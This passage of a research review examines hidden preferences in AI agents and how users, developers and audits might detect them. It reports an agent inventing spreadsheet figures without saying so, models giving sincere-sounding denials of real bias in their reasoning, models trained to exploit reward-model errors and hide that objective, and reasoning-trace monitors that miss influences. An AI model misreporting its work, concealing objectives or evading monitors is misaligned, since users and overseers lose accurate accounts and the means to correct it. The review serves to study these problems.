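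So the models share a preference, and a second opinion from another company's agent would not correct it. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the answer is relevant to its business. But his numbers come from public data, so anyone can recompute them. All five models date from before 2025, so the analysis can't show whether current models have the same preference.

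The preference for AI-written text probably comes from training data. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher marks to text they found predictable, whoever had written it. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, both texts described the same item, so the user lost nothing by the model's choice. On a real shortlist, a polished abstract can displace a more useful paper. Laurito and colleagues are more concerned about writers, because people who can't afford a good model, or don't want to use one, would lose sales and readers to those who use one.

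### Which part of a proof to work on

In each of these tasks, the agent was given a set of options. On a long project, an agent also has to decide what to work on. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) compares such decisions with those of mathematicians.

The researchers used nine projects in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each project consists of many short definitions and intermediate results that build on one another. Contributors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that work can continue elsewhere. The projects' histories contain more than 6,000 changes that contributors saved. For each change, the researchers restored the project to the state just before it, removed everything later, and asked an agent to take the next step. The agents ran on Claude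 Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

Agents favoured gaps marked with "sorry". Of the existing definitions that Claude modified, 92% contained this marker, compared with 80% for Gemini, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 19% for people. People often worked near a gap instead, for example by restating a result to make the gap easier to fill. They also made small changes to connected parts of a proof, with a median of 20 characters per modification, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents. Agents preferred to work close to a proof's basic definitions or final theorems, and worked less on the densely connected middle.

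The researchers also measured how unusual each proof was. They had a language model trained on Lean read it and calculated the average surprise per token:

surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3. Agents were more likely than people to edit proofs with high surprise. Their edits lowered it strongly towards the average, while people's edits left it almost unchanged. But when the statement to be proved was unusual, agents tended to avoid it.

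Some of this regularity may come from the measure, because a language model computes the surprise and text from one model tends to be predictable to another. An agent that rewrote proofs at random would probably also lower the score. That doesn't explain why agents pick unusual proofs to edit, although the data are correlational and can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the project ends up with a more standard proof in place of an unusual one. Gyevnár and DeDeo worry that mathematics will lose unusual methods that might have been useful. This resembles the shared preference for model-written text, except that here the agents produce the familiar text themselves.

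A simpler explanation for the attraction to gaps is that "take the next step" is a vague request, and the markers are the only explicit sign in the files that something remains to be done. The people who left the markers often knew more, such as that a proof had to wait for a result that wasn't available yet, or that the statement itself might change soon. The agents could read the project's history, but they hadn't taken part in the team's discussions. Skill could also play a part, since an isolated gap is easier to work on than a tangled part in the middle of the project. Researchers could test whether missing information is the reason by telling the agents why each gap is there. If the agents still filled the gaps that the team wanted to leave, missing information would not explain their choice.

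The human team later gave new statements to between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 48% (Claude) of the marked definitions that agents chose to edit, so proofs of the old statements would have been at least partly wasted. Much of the other gap-filling is tedious work that mathematicians may be glad to hand over. How much they lose by doing so depends on whether they still do the connecting work in the middle, where Gyevnár and DeDeo expect a proof's main ideas to be.

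### Office work as programming

Agents also choose how to carry out a task. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave professionals and agents the same 16 tasks, which included checking attendance data, predicting share prices, and designing a logo and a company's web page. Three people did each task and four agents did all 16, making 48 human runs and 64 agent runs. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Sonnet 4. All four could click and type in ordinary software as well as write programs.

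The agents wrote programs 93.8% of the time, even to draw logos and make slides. Their broad plans were much like people's, with 83% of steps in common, but their finer steps differed more. These matched the steps of people who wrote programs 34.9% of the time, and those of people who used other software only 7.1% of the time.

Most of this seems to reflect limited skill. The agents had trouble with scanned images and often failed to convert files into the formats that people use. Their models had also been trained on a lot of code. The study didn't select tasks that the agents could do equally well with or without programming, so it can't show that they prefer programming.

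One case doesn't fit that explanation so well. An agent that had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet failed to extract them, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't mention it. After the researchers showed it how people had done the task, it looked at the bills one by one and got the figures right. The agent evidently had the skill but hadn't used it, which suggests a habit. On a different task, where an agent got stuck navigating the files, a human example didn't help.

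The agents' work was clearly worse than people's, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent made one that worked only on a laptop. But programming was only sometimes the problem. It is a fast and reliable way to clean a large spreadsheet, and agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the rest to people. In one test, a person found the files and an agent did the analysis, and together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

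These agents are from 2025, so their success rates are probably out of date, and newer agents may be better at using graphical software. If newer agents still turn most tasks into programs, this will probably affect the battery scientist's plan as well as her files. A program can run a simulation but can't cool a battery to −20 °C, so an agent could favour simulation because it tends to work through programs, even if it doesn't rate simulation as better evidence.

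### The effects side by side

The studies measured their effects in different ways, so the sizes in this table don't rank the preferences by strength.

| Task | Favoured option | Size of effect | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, Allouah and colleagues | Products in the top row | Worth about a doubling of the price for two of three models | Position breaks ties when the user has stated no wishes |
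| Choosing products, hotels and papers, Song and colleagues | Results from certain websites | Worse result chosen 68% of the time from a favoured source, 2% from an avoided one | The website stands in for information that the result lacks |
| Choosing between descriptions, Laurito and colleagues | Text by a model | With GPT-4's text, 89% against 36% for human raters on products, 78% against 61% on papers | Model-written text is more informative, and 13 raters are too few to rule this out |
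| Choosing where to edit a proof, Gyevnár and DeDeo | Marked gaps | 59–92% of modifications, against 19% for people | The request was vague and the agents didn't know why the gaps were there |
| Editing unusual proofs, Gyevnár and DeDeo | More regular proofs | Surprise fell strongly towards the average, but hardly changed after people's edits | One model's text looks predictable to another |
| Office work, Wang, Shao and colleagues | Writing programs | 93.8% program use | Agents were poor at reading images and using graphical software |

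## What it means for a preference to be hidden

Song and colleagues could tell that agents favour certain websites because they ran thousands of searches and swapped the sources. Someone who asks one of those agents for a hotel sees only one result and can't detect the preference. The agent has the same preference in both cases, so whether a preference is hidden depends on who is observing and what evidence they have.

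The observer may not know that the agent has the preference. They may know that something is biasing the results but not what the agent favours. Or they may know what it favours but not which parts of the work this affected.

### Hidden from whom

The battery scientist can't tell from 15 good titles that her agent has a preference. If she reads several lists and notices many simulation papers, she may suspect a preference for simulation when the agent really favours a website where simulation papers are common. Even if she knows that it favours simulation, she may not know whether this affected the search, the shortlist or the wording of the summaries, so she doesn't know which step to redo.

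Developers can run a model as often as they like and look inside it, but they may not think to test for a particular preference. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another AI company. The researchers say the tests in published model cards do not capture failures of this kind. A developer may also find a preference without understanding it. Gilg and colleagues found an internal direction in Gemma that changes the model's choices but may represent something broader than liking. Even a developer who understands a preference well doesn't see how it affected the scientist's search.

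A preference can even be hidden from the model itself, in the sense that the model's reports don't reflect it even though nobody trained the model to conceal it. In Yamin and colleagues' study, for example, models described their own decision costs badly.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) uses a narrower definition, under which a model has a hidden objective if it consistently behaves as if pursuing that objective and generally doesn't disclose it when asked. An agent that truthfully answers "I like simulations" has no hidden objective in this sense, but its preference is still hidden from the scientist if she has no reason to ask.

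### What the choices reveal

Every user can see at least some of an agent's choices. Take the agent that picks its favourite 55% of the time, and suppose the scientist tests whether it departs from 50–50. She accepts a 5% risk of suspecting a neutral agent and wants an 80% chance of detecting the lean. The number of independent choices she needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]²

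n ≈ [(0.980 + 0.418) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The first square root is the standard deviation of a single choice by a neutral agent, and the second is that of a choice by the leaning agent. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

A shortlist contains 15 choices, so she would need 52 shortlists to detect the 55-to-45 lean. With only one, she would detect it about 5% of the time, hardly more often than she would wrongly suspect a neutral agent. A lean half as large, 52.5 to 47.5, takes about 3,100 choices to detect. Stronger preferences take far fewer, about 100 choices for a preference of 100 Elo points and about six for one of 600 points.

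The calculation also assumes that a neutral agent would choose simulation half the time and that simulation is the feature to count. She doesn't know either of these, and the first depends on papers she never saw. If she checks 20 features and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the number of choices she needs rises to about 1,490.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with an automated method. A language model reads 30 cases and suggests features that might affect decisions, without seeing the tested model's decisions. The method then produces two versions of each case, such as a loan application with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion. It counts only pairs in which the decision flips as evidence. If the feature makes no difference, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other.

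The method was applied to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, with between 766 and 2,500 cases available for each feature. The hiring biases it found were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision flipped. The method also found biases that earlier manual work hadn't covered, such as one model's preference for job candidates with better Spanish. A third of the reported biases are uncertain because their confidence intervals include zero.

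One of Betley and colleagues' experiments resembles the scientist's situation. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a less interesting one, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 listed a paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper was also more favourable to leaving the current job when Anthropic had made the offer. The paper is relevant in both cases, so neither user would have found anything wrong with their list.

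### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. If this trace mentions the preference, the scientist needs only one run, not 780 choices.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested how often reasoning traces reveal an influence on a model's answer. They gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, tasks containing an irrelevant detail that pushed the model towards one answer. For example, a prompt asking the model to choose between two flights might mention criticism of one airline's labour practices. The implicit version mentioned the detail in passing, while in the explicit version the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the trace and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer.

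The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the detail had shifted the model's behaviour. The last column covers implicit details combined with a system prompt telling the model to focus on what matters for the task.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
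| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% in six models, 75% in Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models instructed to hide an influence often revealed it by writing about the instructions. They usually mentioned the influence less when nobody had asked them to hide anything, except when choosing a software library.

The extra prompt is one a careful developer might add. In the everyday choices, it told models to focus on practical matters such as price and timing. This barely reduced how often they switched, but it almost eliminated the evidence in the traces. If the scientist tells her agent to judge papers only on quality, she may likewise get the same shortlist with less evidence in the trace.

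Traces revealed more when a model had to work out the connection that influenced its choice. In one variant, the model had to link the airline to its labour violation through a chain of facts scattered across the prompt. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write out the steps once chains reached six links, but Claude Sonnet and Opus didn't have to until chains reached 15, so this gain in detection may shrink as models improve.

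The researchers also told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, help that the scientist wouldn't have. Most of the tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, the ease of detecting such influences from a trace, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

A remark about an airline is an influence from outside, whereas the scientist's agent would bring its preference with it. Betley and colleagues studied this second situation with the giraffe question and similar estimates, in which the answer decided whether a good or a bad cause got the money. A single estimate can't show bias, since an unbiased model also lands on the good cause's side about half the time. But the researchers could calculate how many runs must have been biased. If 90% of the estimates help the good cause, and biased runs always do so, the biased share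 is:

(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 80%

The share was around 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% for GPT-5.6. The researchers gave each model the benefit of the doubt by attributing the bias to its frankest traces first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6, traces in which the model openly aimed for the good cause could account for much of the bias. The Claude models produced too few such traces, so many of their biased runs must have contained assurances that the estimate was honest. The researchers developed most of their tasks on Claude models, so the comparison between companies is unfair, but the results are still good evidence that a trace can contain a sincere-sounding denial of a real bias.

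### The model's own account

The scientist could ask her agent what it likes, but Betley and colleagues' experiment with leisure activities suggests that the answer might be accurate and still not help her much. GPT-5.5 scored how much it liked each of 100 activities, and these scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity when a user asked it to choose at random. So the model reported its preferences fairly well, but it usually presented its picks as random even though its preferences affected them.

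Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the digits after seeing them. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. The liking scores may partly reflect what the models judged best for the user. These scores usually predicted the picks better than separate ratings of user benefit did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out.

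Self-reports were less accurate in Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, perhaps because saying that one likes hiking is easier than putting a number on how bad it is to miss an illness.

Betley and colleagues consider two explanations for the denials. A model may aim to be unbiased but lack the introspective access to detect that it is failing, or training may have penalised admissions of bias. The first explanation fits the giraffe estimates better than the leisure activity choices, where some traces showed a model deliberately choosing its favourite before telling the user the pick was random. In those cases, the preference was hidden only from people who didn't read the trace.

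Disclosure can also be too vague to use. In the job-offer task, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. This is far better than the other models, which mostly did so less than 1% of the time. But if an agent gave the same kind of disclosure with a list of papers, the user still wouldn't know which papers were there because of the conflict.

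A user may not need an honest account if she can remove whatever the preference responds to. In another of these experiments, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models, and the agents favoured some of those names. None of their reports to the user mentioned this preference. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The scientist could hide each paper's source website in the same way, but not whether the paper reports a simulation, because the agent has to read the paper.

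### Internals and audits

Developers can try to find a model's preferences without relying on the model to disclose them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this with a model in which they had planted an objective. During training, companies often score a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the remaining five, and new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

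Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three could inspect its internals and training data, and all three found the objective by discovering the documents about reward models' errors. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes this failure and stresses how much the other teams relied on the training data.

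An ordinary user has the same access as the fourth team and much less time. The other three teams had an advantage that developers usually won't have, because the model's preference came from a small set of documents that stated it outright. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the task unrealistically easy.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools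 that read or altered the tested model's internal activity did less well overall, though they helped with some models.

The tools' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts with some models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. With models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared under stronger training against confession. An agent's preference for simulation would presumably come from many ordinary examples, which makes it more like the second, harder case. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that models often confessed readily before the training against confession, so asking might work better for an ordinary preference than these figures suggest.

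An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this as one of two major challenges for audits. Suppose half of all agents have a certain preference, and an audit detects it 58% of the time with no false alarms. An agent with a clean result still has about a 30% chance of having the preference (0.21/0.71).

These audits examined models, but an agent also includes tools, standing instructions and often memories of its user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for testing these other parts. TRACE runs an agent in open-source software, changes one component at a time, and records everything the model reads and does.

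Hagar examined how memories affect which sources agents cite on the 2026 US midterm elections. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions, and each question always came with the same ten search results. The agent's memory was either empty or contained a short note about the user. Across 3,000 trials, a note that the user likes to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusts mainstream media raised the citation of articles with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points on average. This effect varied widely by model. In Claude Opus 5.5, citation of those articles rose from 24% to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited them. Notes about the user's occupation or houseplant had no reliable effect.

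The agents had no instructions about how to use the memories, and the software hid them from the user. Many users would welcome seeing a publisher they like, but if the scientist once praised a simulation journal, her agent might favour its papers long after she has forgotten the remark. A developer who tests the same model with an empty memory would not find this preference.

### What users notice

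*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that shows people which decisions an AI made for them. It splits a conversation into the specific requirements for the result, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and traces whether the person or the AI introduced each one or prompted the other to. In 638 real conversations, the AI contributed only 11% to 26% of the goal shaping, but its share was larger for detailed requirements than for the overall aim.

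Ten people then planned a trip with an AI and looked at their own conversation in CoTrace. Nine noticed things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

The sample is small, and the tool's scores may have swayed people's ratings. CoTrace also shows only individual decisions. The scientist could learn from it that her agent chose to exclude conference papers, but she would need many more conversations to find out whether it usually does.

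The tool may also miss decisions that an agent makes without writing about them. In simulations, assistants introduced 42.9% of requirements when they had to send a message before each action and 24.5% when they could act without one. Kim and colleagues conclude that assistants shape goals more when they have to communicate first, but some of the difference could be choices that assistants made without mentioning them when no message was required.

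Helping to design an agent doesn't necessarily make people more aware of its preferences. In Fell's study, 12 people helped design their own household-energy agents, and then each person and their agent separately answered the same new questions. Ten of the 12 then strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the match between a person's answers and their agent's ranged from almost complete to almost none. When asked whether they supported a proposal, people sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did. When a person and their agent took opposite sides on a proposal to slow down car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was always in favour and the person against.

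The participants hadn't seen this comparison. They had seen their agent in an interview where they could correct its mistakes until it gave a suitable answer, and some had moved towards the agent's view when they found it better expressed than their own. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". People's opinions on unfamiliar topics also change from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove that an agent was wrong. But such changes wouldn't explain why all the disagreements on car charging went the same way. No participant could have noticed this pattern from their own agent alone.

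### Human colleagues are opaque too

A human research assistant might also fill the shortlist with simulations, and the scientist might not know why. If people have always managed to work with colleagues whose minds they can't read, it isn't obvious why an agent should worry her more.

Kim and colleagues' study provides a little direct evidence of a difference, because its participants also planned a trip with another person. Indirect influence, where one party prompts the other to introduce a requirement, made up 25.3% of influential remarks in conversations with the AI and 14.8% in conversations between people. Kim and colleagues suggest that people more often acknowledge a suggestion and settle the matter openly. But these figures come from five pairs planning holidays, and one person's share of the goal-setting in the human pairs ranged from 7.4% to 100%.

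The scientist may have worked with her assistant for years and know which of his recommendations turned out well. Such a track record reveals strong preferences well, but by the calculation above, revealing a 55 to 45 lean would take 780 comparable choices, whether the assistant is a person or an agent. Agents can build up a record faster than people, but companies also replace them faster, and the old record may then be misleading, as it was when an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias.

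She can also guess why her assistant favours simulations, because she knows what might make her favour them herself. He may have trained as a programmer or had a bad year in the laboratory. Language models learn from human writing, so such guesses may sometimes work for them too. But someone guessing this way would not have predicted how much more often models choose model-written product descriptions than people do.

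The human assistant is also more accountable than an agent. He can lose his reputation or his job if he steers the scientist's research for his own ends, whereas an agent has nothing comparable to lose, though the company that sells it does. This mainly deters deliberate steering. It does little about a slight lean that the assistant doesn't know he has, because nobody can hold him responsible for something nobody has noticed. So for a single scientist with a single list, the objection is largely right about weak preferences.

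The argument is much less convincing for a whole field. Human assistants have different preferences, while copies of one model mostly share the same ones. The copies are also easier to test than any colleague. A researcher can give one agent the same 60 papers hundreds of times in different orders, or change a single feature and run it again, and the result will apply to every copy with the same instructions and memories. If 52 scientists each receive one shortlist of 15 papers, together they have 780 of the agents' choices, which is enough to detect the shared preference. But somebody would have to collect all the lists and find out which papers the agents left out, and at present the company that runs the agents is best placed to do that.

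## How closely preferences must match for delegation to pay

People keep assistants and advisers whose preferences differ from their own because the help outweighs the harm from the difference. Kees and janus say that AI preferences pose no immediate problem while they are aligned with ours, but do not specify how close the match must be or which tasks it must cover.

### Three kinds of agreement

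The battery scientist and her agent may agree on a single task. If her laboratory has no cold chamber this year, a simulation is the sensible next experiment, and an agent that favours simulation will propose what she would have chosen anyway. Agreement on all the tasks she is likely to give it is a stronger condition, and it fails if a chamber arrives next year. A further condition is that she would still endorse the agent's choices after seeing what it left out. If she likes simulations as much as the agent does, but only because nobody has shown her the good laboratory papers, she would approve every shortlist now and regret it once she had read those papers.

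If "aligned" means that users would endorse the agent's choices once they understood them, alignment is hard to achieve, because people have trouble conveying even the preferences they already act on. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the earlier ones, but 71% from the instructions. With only two earlier choices, it predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the full set of choices, so most of the difficulty was in writing the instructions.

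An agent can therefore depart from a user's wishes quite often without having any preference of its own, although some of the mismatch must come from people choosing inconsistently. When people had to pick which of the two agents would act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

Past choices are also an imperfect standard. Some people preferred a sure prize to a larger, risky one, but reversed their preference when the chance of winning each prize fell by the same factor. An agent that copies this reversal matches choices that the person might not defend on reflection.

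### What a bias costs

Economists study the trade-off between an agent's knowledge and its bias with a model that goes back to Bengt Holmström. Suppose the scientist must decide what share of her budget to spend on simulation. The best share is θ. She knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while her agent has read the literature and knows θ exactly. If she spends a share a, her loss is (a − θ)². The agent likes simulation and spends θ + b, where b is its bias:

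loss from delegating = (θ + b − θ)² = b²

If she decides alone, the best she can do is spend half:

loss from deciding alone = ∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Delegation is worthwhile if b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias of less than about 0.29 in either direction. An agent that always overspends on simulation by 20 percentage points would still be better than no agent.

The limit on the bias is high in this model because she knows so little about the best share. If she can already narrow it down to a range of width w, her expected loss from deciding alone is w²/12, and the limit falls to 0.29w. For a range of 0.2, that is about 0.06. The limit also falls if the agent is imperfectly informed. If its estimate of θ has a standard deviation of 0.2, and she knows only as much as in the original model, the expected loss from delegating is b² + 0.04 and the bias has to stay below about 0.21.

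Small biases at successive steps can add up to more than this tolerance. If ten steps of a workflow each raise the final share by 0.05, the total bias is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25, three times the loss from deciding alone. If each step were instead equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.05, independently of the others, the average loss would be 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. Ten biases in the same direction must average less than 0.029 for delegation to produce a smaller loss than deciding alone.

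### A bias she cannot see

When the scientist doesn't know the bias, her expected loss from delegating is:

E[b²] = (average b)² + variance of b

Suppose half of the available agents overspend on simulation by 0.3, the other half underspend by 0.3, and she can't tell which kind she has. The average bias is zero, but the standard deviation is 0.3, so her expected loss from delegating is 0.3², or 0.09. That is more than the 0.083 she would expect to lose by deciding alone, so she should not delegate.

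If she knew the agent's bias, and the agent didn't react to her correction, she would subtract it. If an agent with a bias of 0.3 recommended 0.8, she would infer that the best share is 0.5 and lose nothing. The whole loss of 0.09 therefore comes from not knowing the bias. More generally, subtracting the average bias removes the first term of the formula and leaves the variance.

So opacity does harm separate from that of misalignment. A large bias that she knows about can hurt her less than a small one that varies from agent to agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same formula and treats the variance as a measure of interpretability, with a lower variance meaning that people understand the agent better. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also puts wrong objectives and information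 gaps on separate axes, and notes that each can make the other worse. But the two harms are not fully independent, because opacity about preferences would do no harm if every agent's bias were zero.

Subtraction works for a budget share because the scientist can recover θ from the agent's answer, but she can't recover missing laboratory papers from a shortlist. She could instead ask for nine laboratory papers when she wants seven. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) show in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that a user can completely cancel an AI's distortion this way if she knows the distortion and the available options and can express any preference. If she doesn't know the options, the adjustment can make the shortlist worse. For example, if the search found only seven good laboratory papers, asking for nine gets her two bad ones.

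### An agent that expects the correction

If an agent wants money spent on simulation and expects the scientist to subtract 0.12 from its recommendation, it has a reason to recommend 0.12 more. The scientist would expect that too and subtract more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem as an informed sender advising a receiver who makes the decision. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which interval θ lies in.

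With a bias of 0.12, the agent can convey at most two messages, "low" and "high". The scientist responds to each with the midpoint of its interval. If t is the border between the intervals, the midpoints are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. At the border, the agent must find the two responses equally good, so its own ideal has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b = 0.26

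She then spends 0.13 if the advice is "low" and 0.63 if it is "high". At a bias of 0.25, the border reaches zero and the advice gives her no information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, gives the exact intervals for several smaller biases. The losses in this table follow from those intervals and the formulas above.

| Bias | Messages the advice can convey | Loss from taking advice | Loss from delegating |
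|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegating the decision beats asking for advice in every row except the last. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds generally as long as the conflict of preferences is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which goes against the common advice to let an agent propose and a person approve.

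Whether these results apply to the scientist depends on her agent. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that the comparison holds because language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a reporting policy beforehand. But the analysis also assumes that the agent adjusts its report to her response, as one with a coordinating preference might. An agent with a plain tendency towards simulation would keep adding 0.12 however much she subtracted. With that kind of agent, she loses nothing by correcting the advice, and a veto can only help if she uses it well.

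Advice can be useless for another reason, even when it is accurate. Immorlica and colleagues note that companies tend to judge AI advice by how helpful it seems at the time, which can reward an AI for stressing an option's surprising features over its typical ones. They construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from an AI that gives only accurate information.

### Limits on what the agent may do

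The scientist can also let the agent choose within limits. If she knows that it overspends by b, her best rule in this model is to cap the share at 1 − b. The cap makes the agent choose too little when θ is very high, but it prevents some of the overspending and reduces the loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³. With the cap, delegating is better than deciding alone up to a bias of 0.5, compared with 0.29 under full delegation.

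Limits also help when the bias is hidden. For the agents that are equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, requiring the share to stay between 0.3 and 0.7 reduces the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.054. Delegation becomes worthwhile again, even though she still doesn't know which way her agent is biased.

Bergemann and colleagues solve the case where the user knows that the bias is never negative but not how large it is. If no possible bias exceeds the cap, the best cap is:

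cap = 1 − √((average b)² + variance of b)

They show that setting different limits for agents that report different biases never does better than this one cap. A more biased agent would claim whatever bias got it the looser limit. The scientist therefore gains nothing by asking the agent about its preferences if the agent answers strategically.

They also find that more variance in the bias sometimes lowers the loss. If the bias is certain to be 0.4, the best cap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.0747. If it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the best cap is 0.588 and the loss is 0.0726. The cap restrains the more biased agent, while the less biased one uses its freedom well. If the person delegating could tell the two agents apart and set a separate cap for each, the average loss would fall further, to 0.0687.

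A more cautious user might plan for the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a user who knows the largest possible upward bias but not how likely each value is. The rule that protects her best treats the agent as if it had that bias. She therefore gives a nearly unbiased agent no more freedom than a badly biased one, which is another disadvantage of not knowing the agent's preferences.

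### Trusting an agent with every task

An agent can be worth using for one budget and still be a bad choice for everything else. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask what it would take for a user to prefer delegation in every decision she might face. With π for her beliefs and u for her utilities, they require for every set of options and every option a in it:

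E_π[u(the agent's choice)] ≥ E_π[u(a)]

Their Theorem 3.4 states that this holds exactly when the user and the agent agree in a strong sense. If the user learned what the agent believes and values, the agent would have to strictly prefer one option to another whenever she then did, and she would have to be at least as confident in X as in Y whenever the agent considered X more probable. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

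The proof shows that any single disagreement can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that, if the agent had certain beliefs and values, the person delegating would prefer a laboratory test and the agent would prefer a simulation. We can then construct two options that differ only when the agent has those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to the test and the other to the simulation. The agent chooses the simulation, so she does worse than if she had chosen for herself.

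Both parties must maximise expected utility for the theorem to hold. The extended version of the paper (2025) lists four more conditions:

- **Clarity:** the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- **Richness:** for any two options, there is also an option that amounts to one of them if some event happens and to the other if it doesn't.
- **Stochastic choice:** an agent that is indifferent between two options might take either.
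- **Constant acts:** two of the options have guaranteed outcomes, and the user strictly prefers one of these outcomes.

The proof depends heavily on richness, which supplies the tailor-made decision it uses. The battery scientist will never face most decisions of this kind, so she can accept an agent that fails the theorem's test. The theorem also allows the agent to have preferences where she has none. If she doesn't care which of two papers she reads, an agent that always picks the simulation paper does her no harm. But she may still care a good deal whether her whole shortlist consists of simulation papers.

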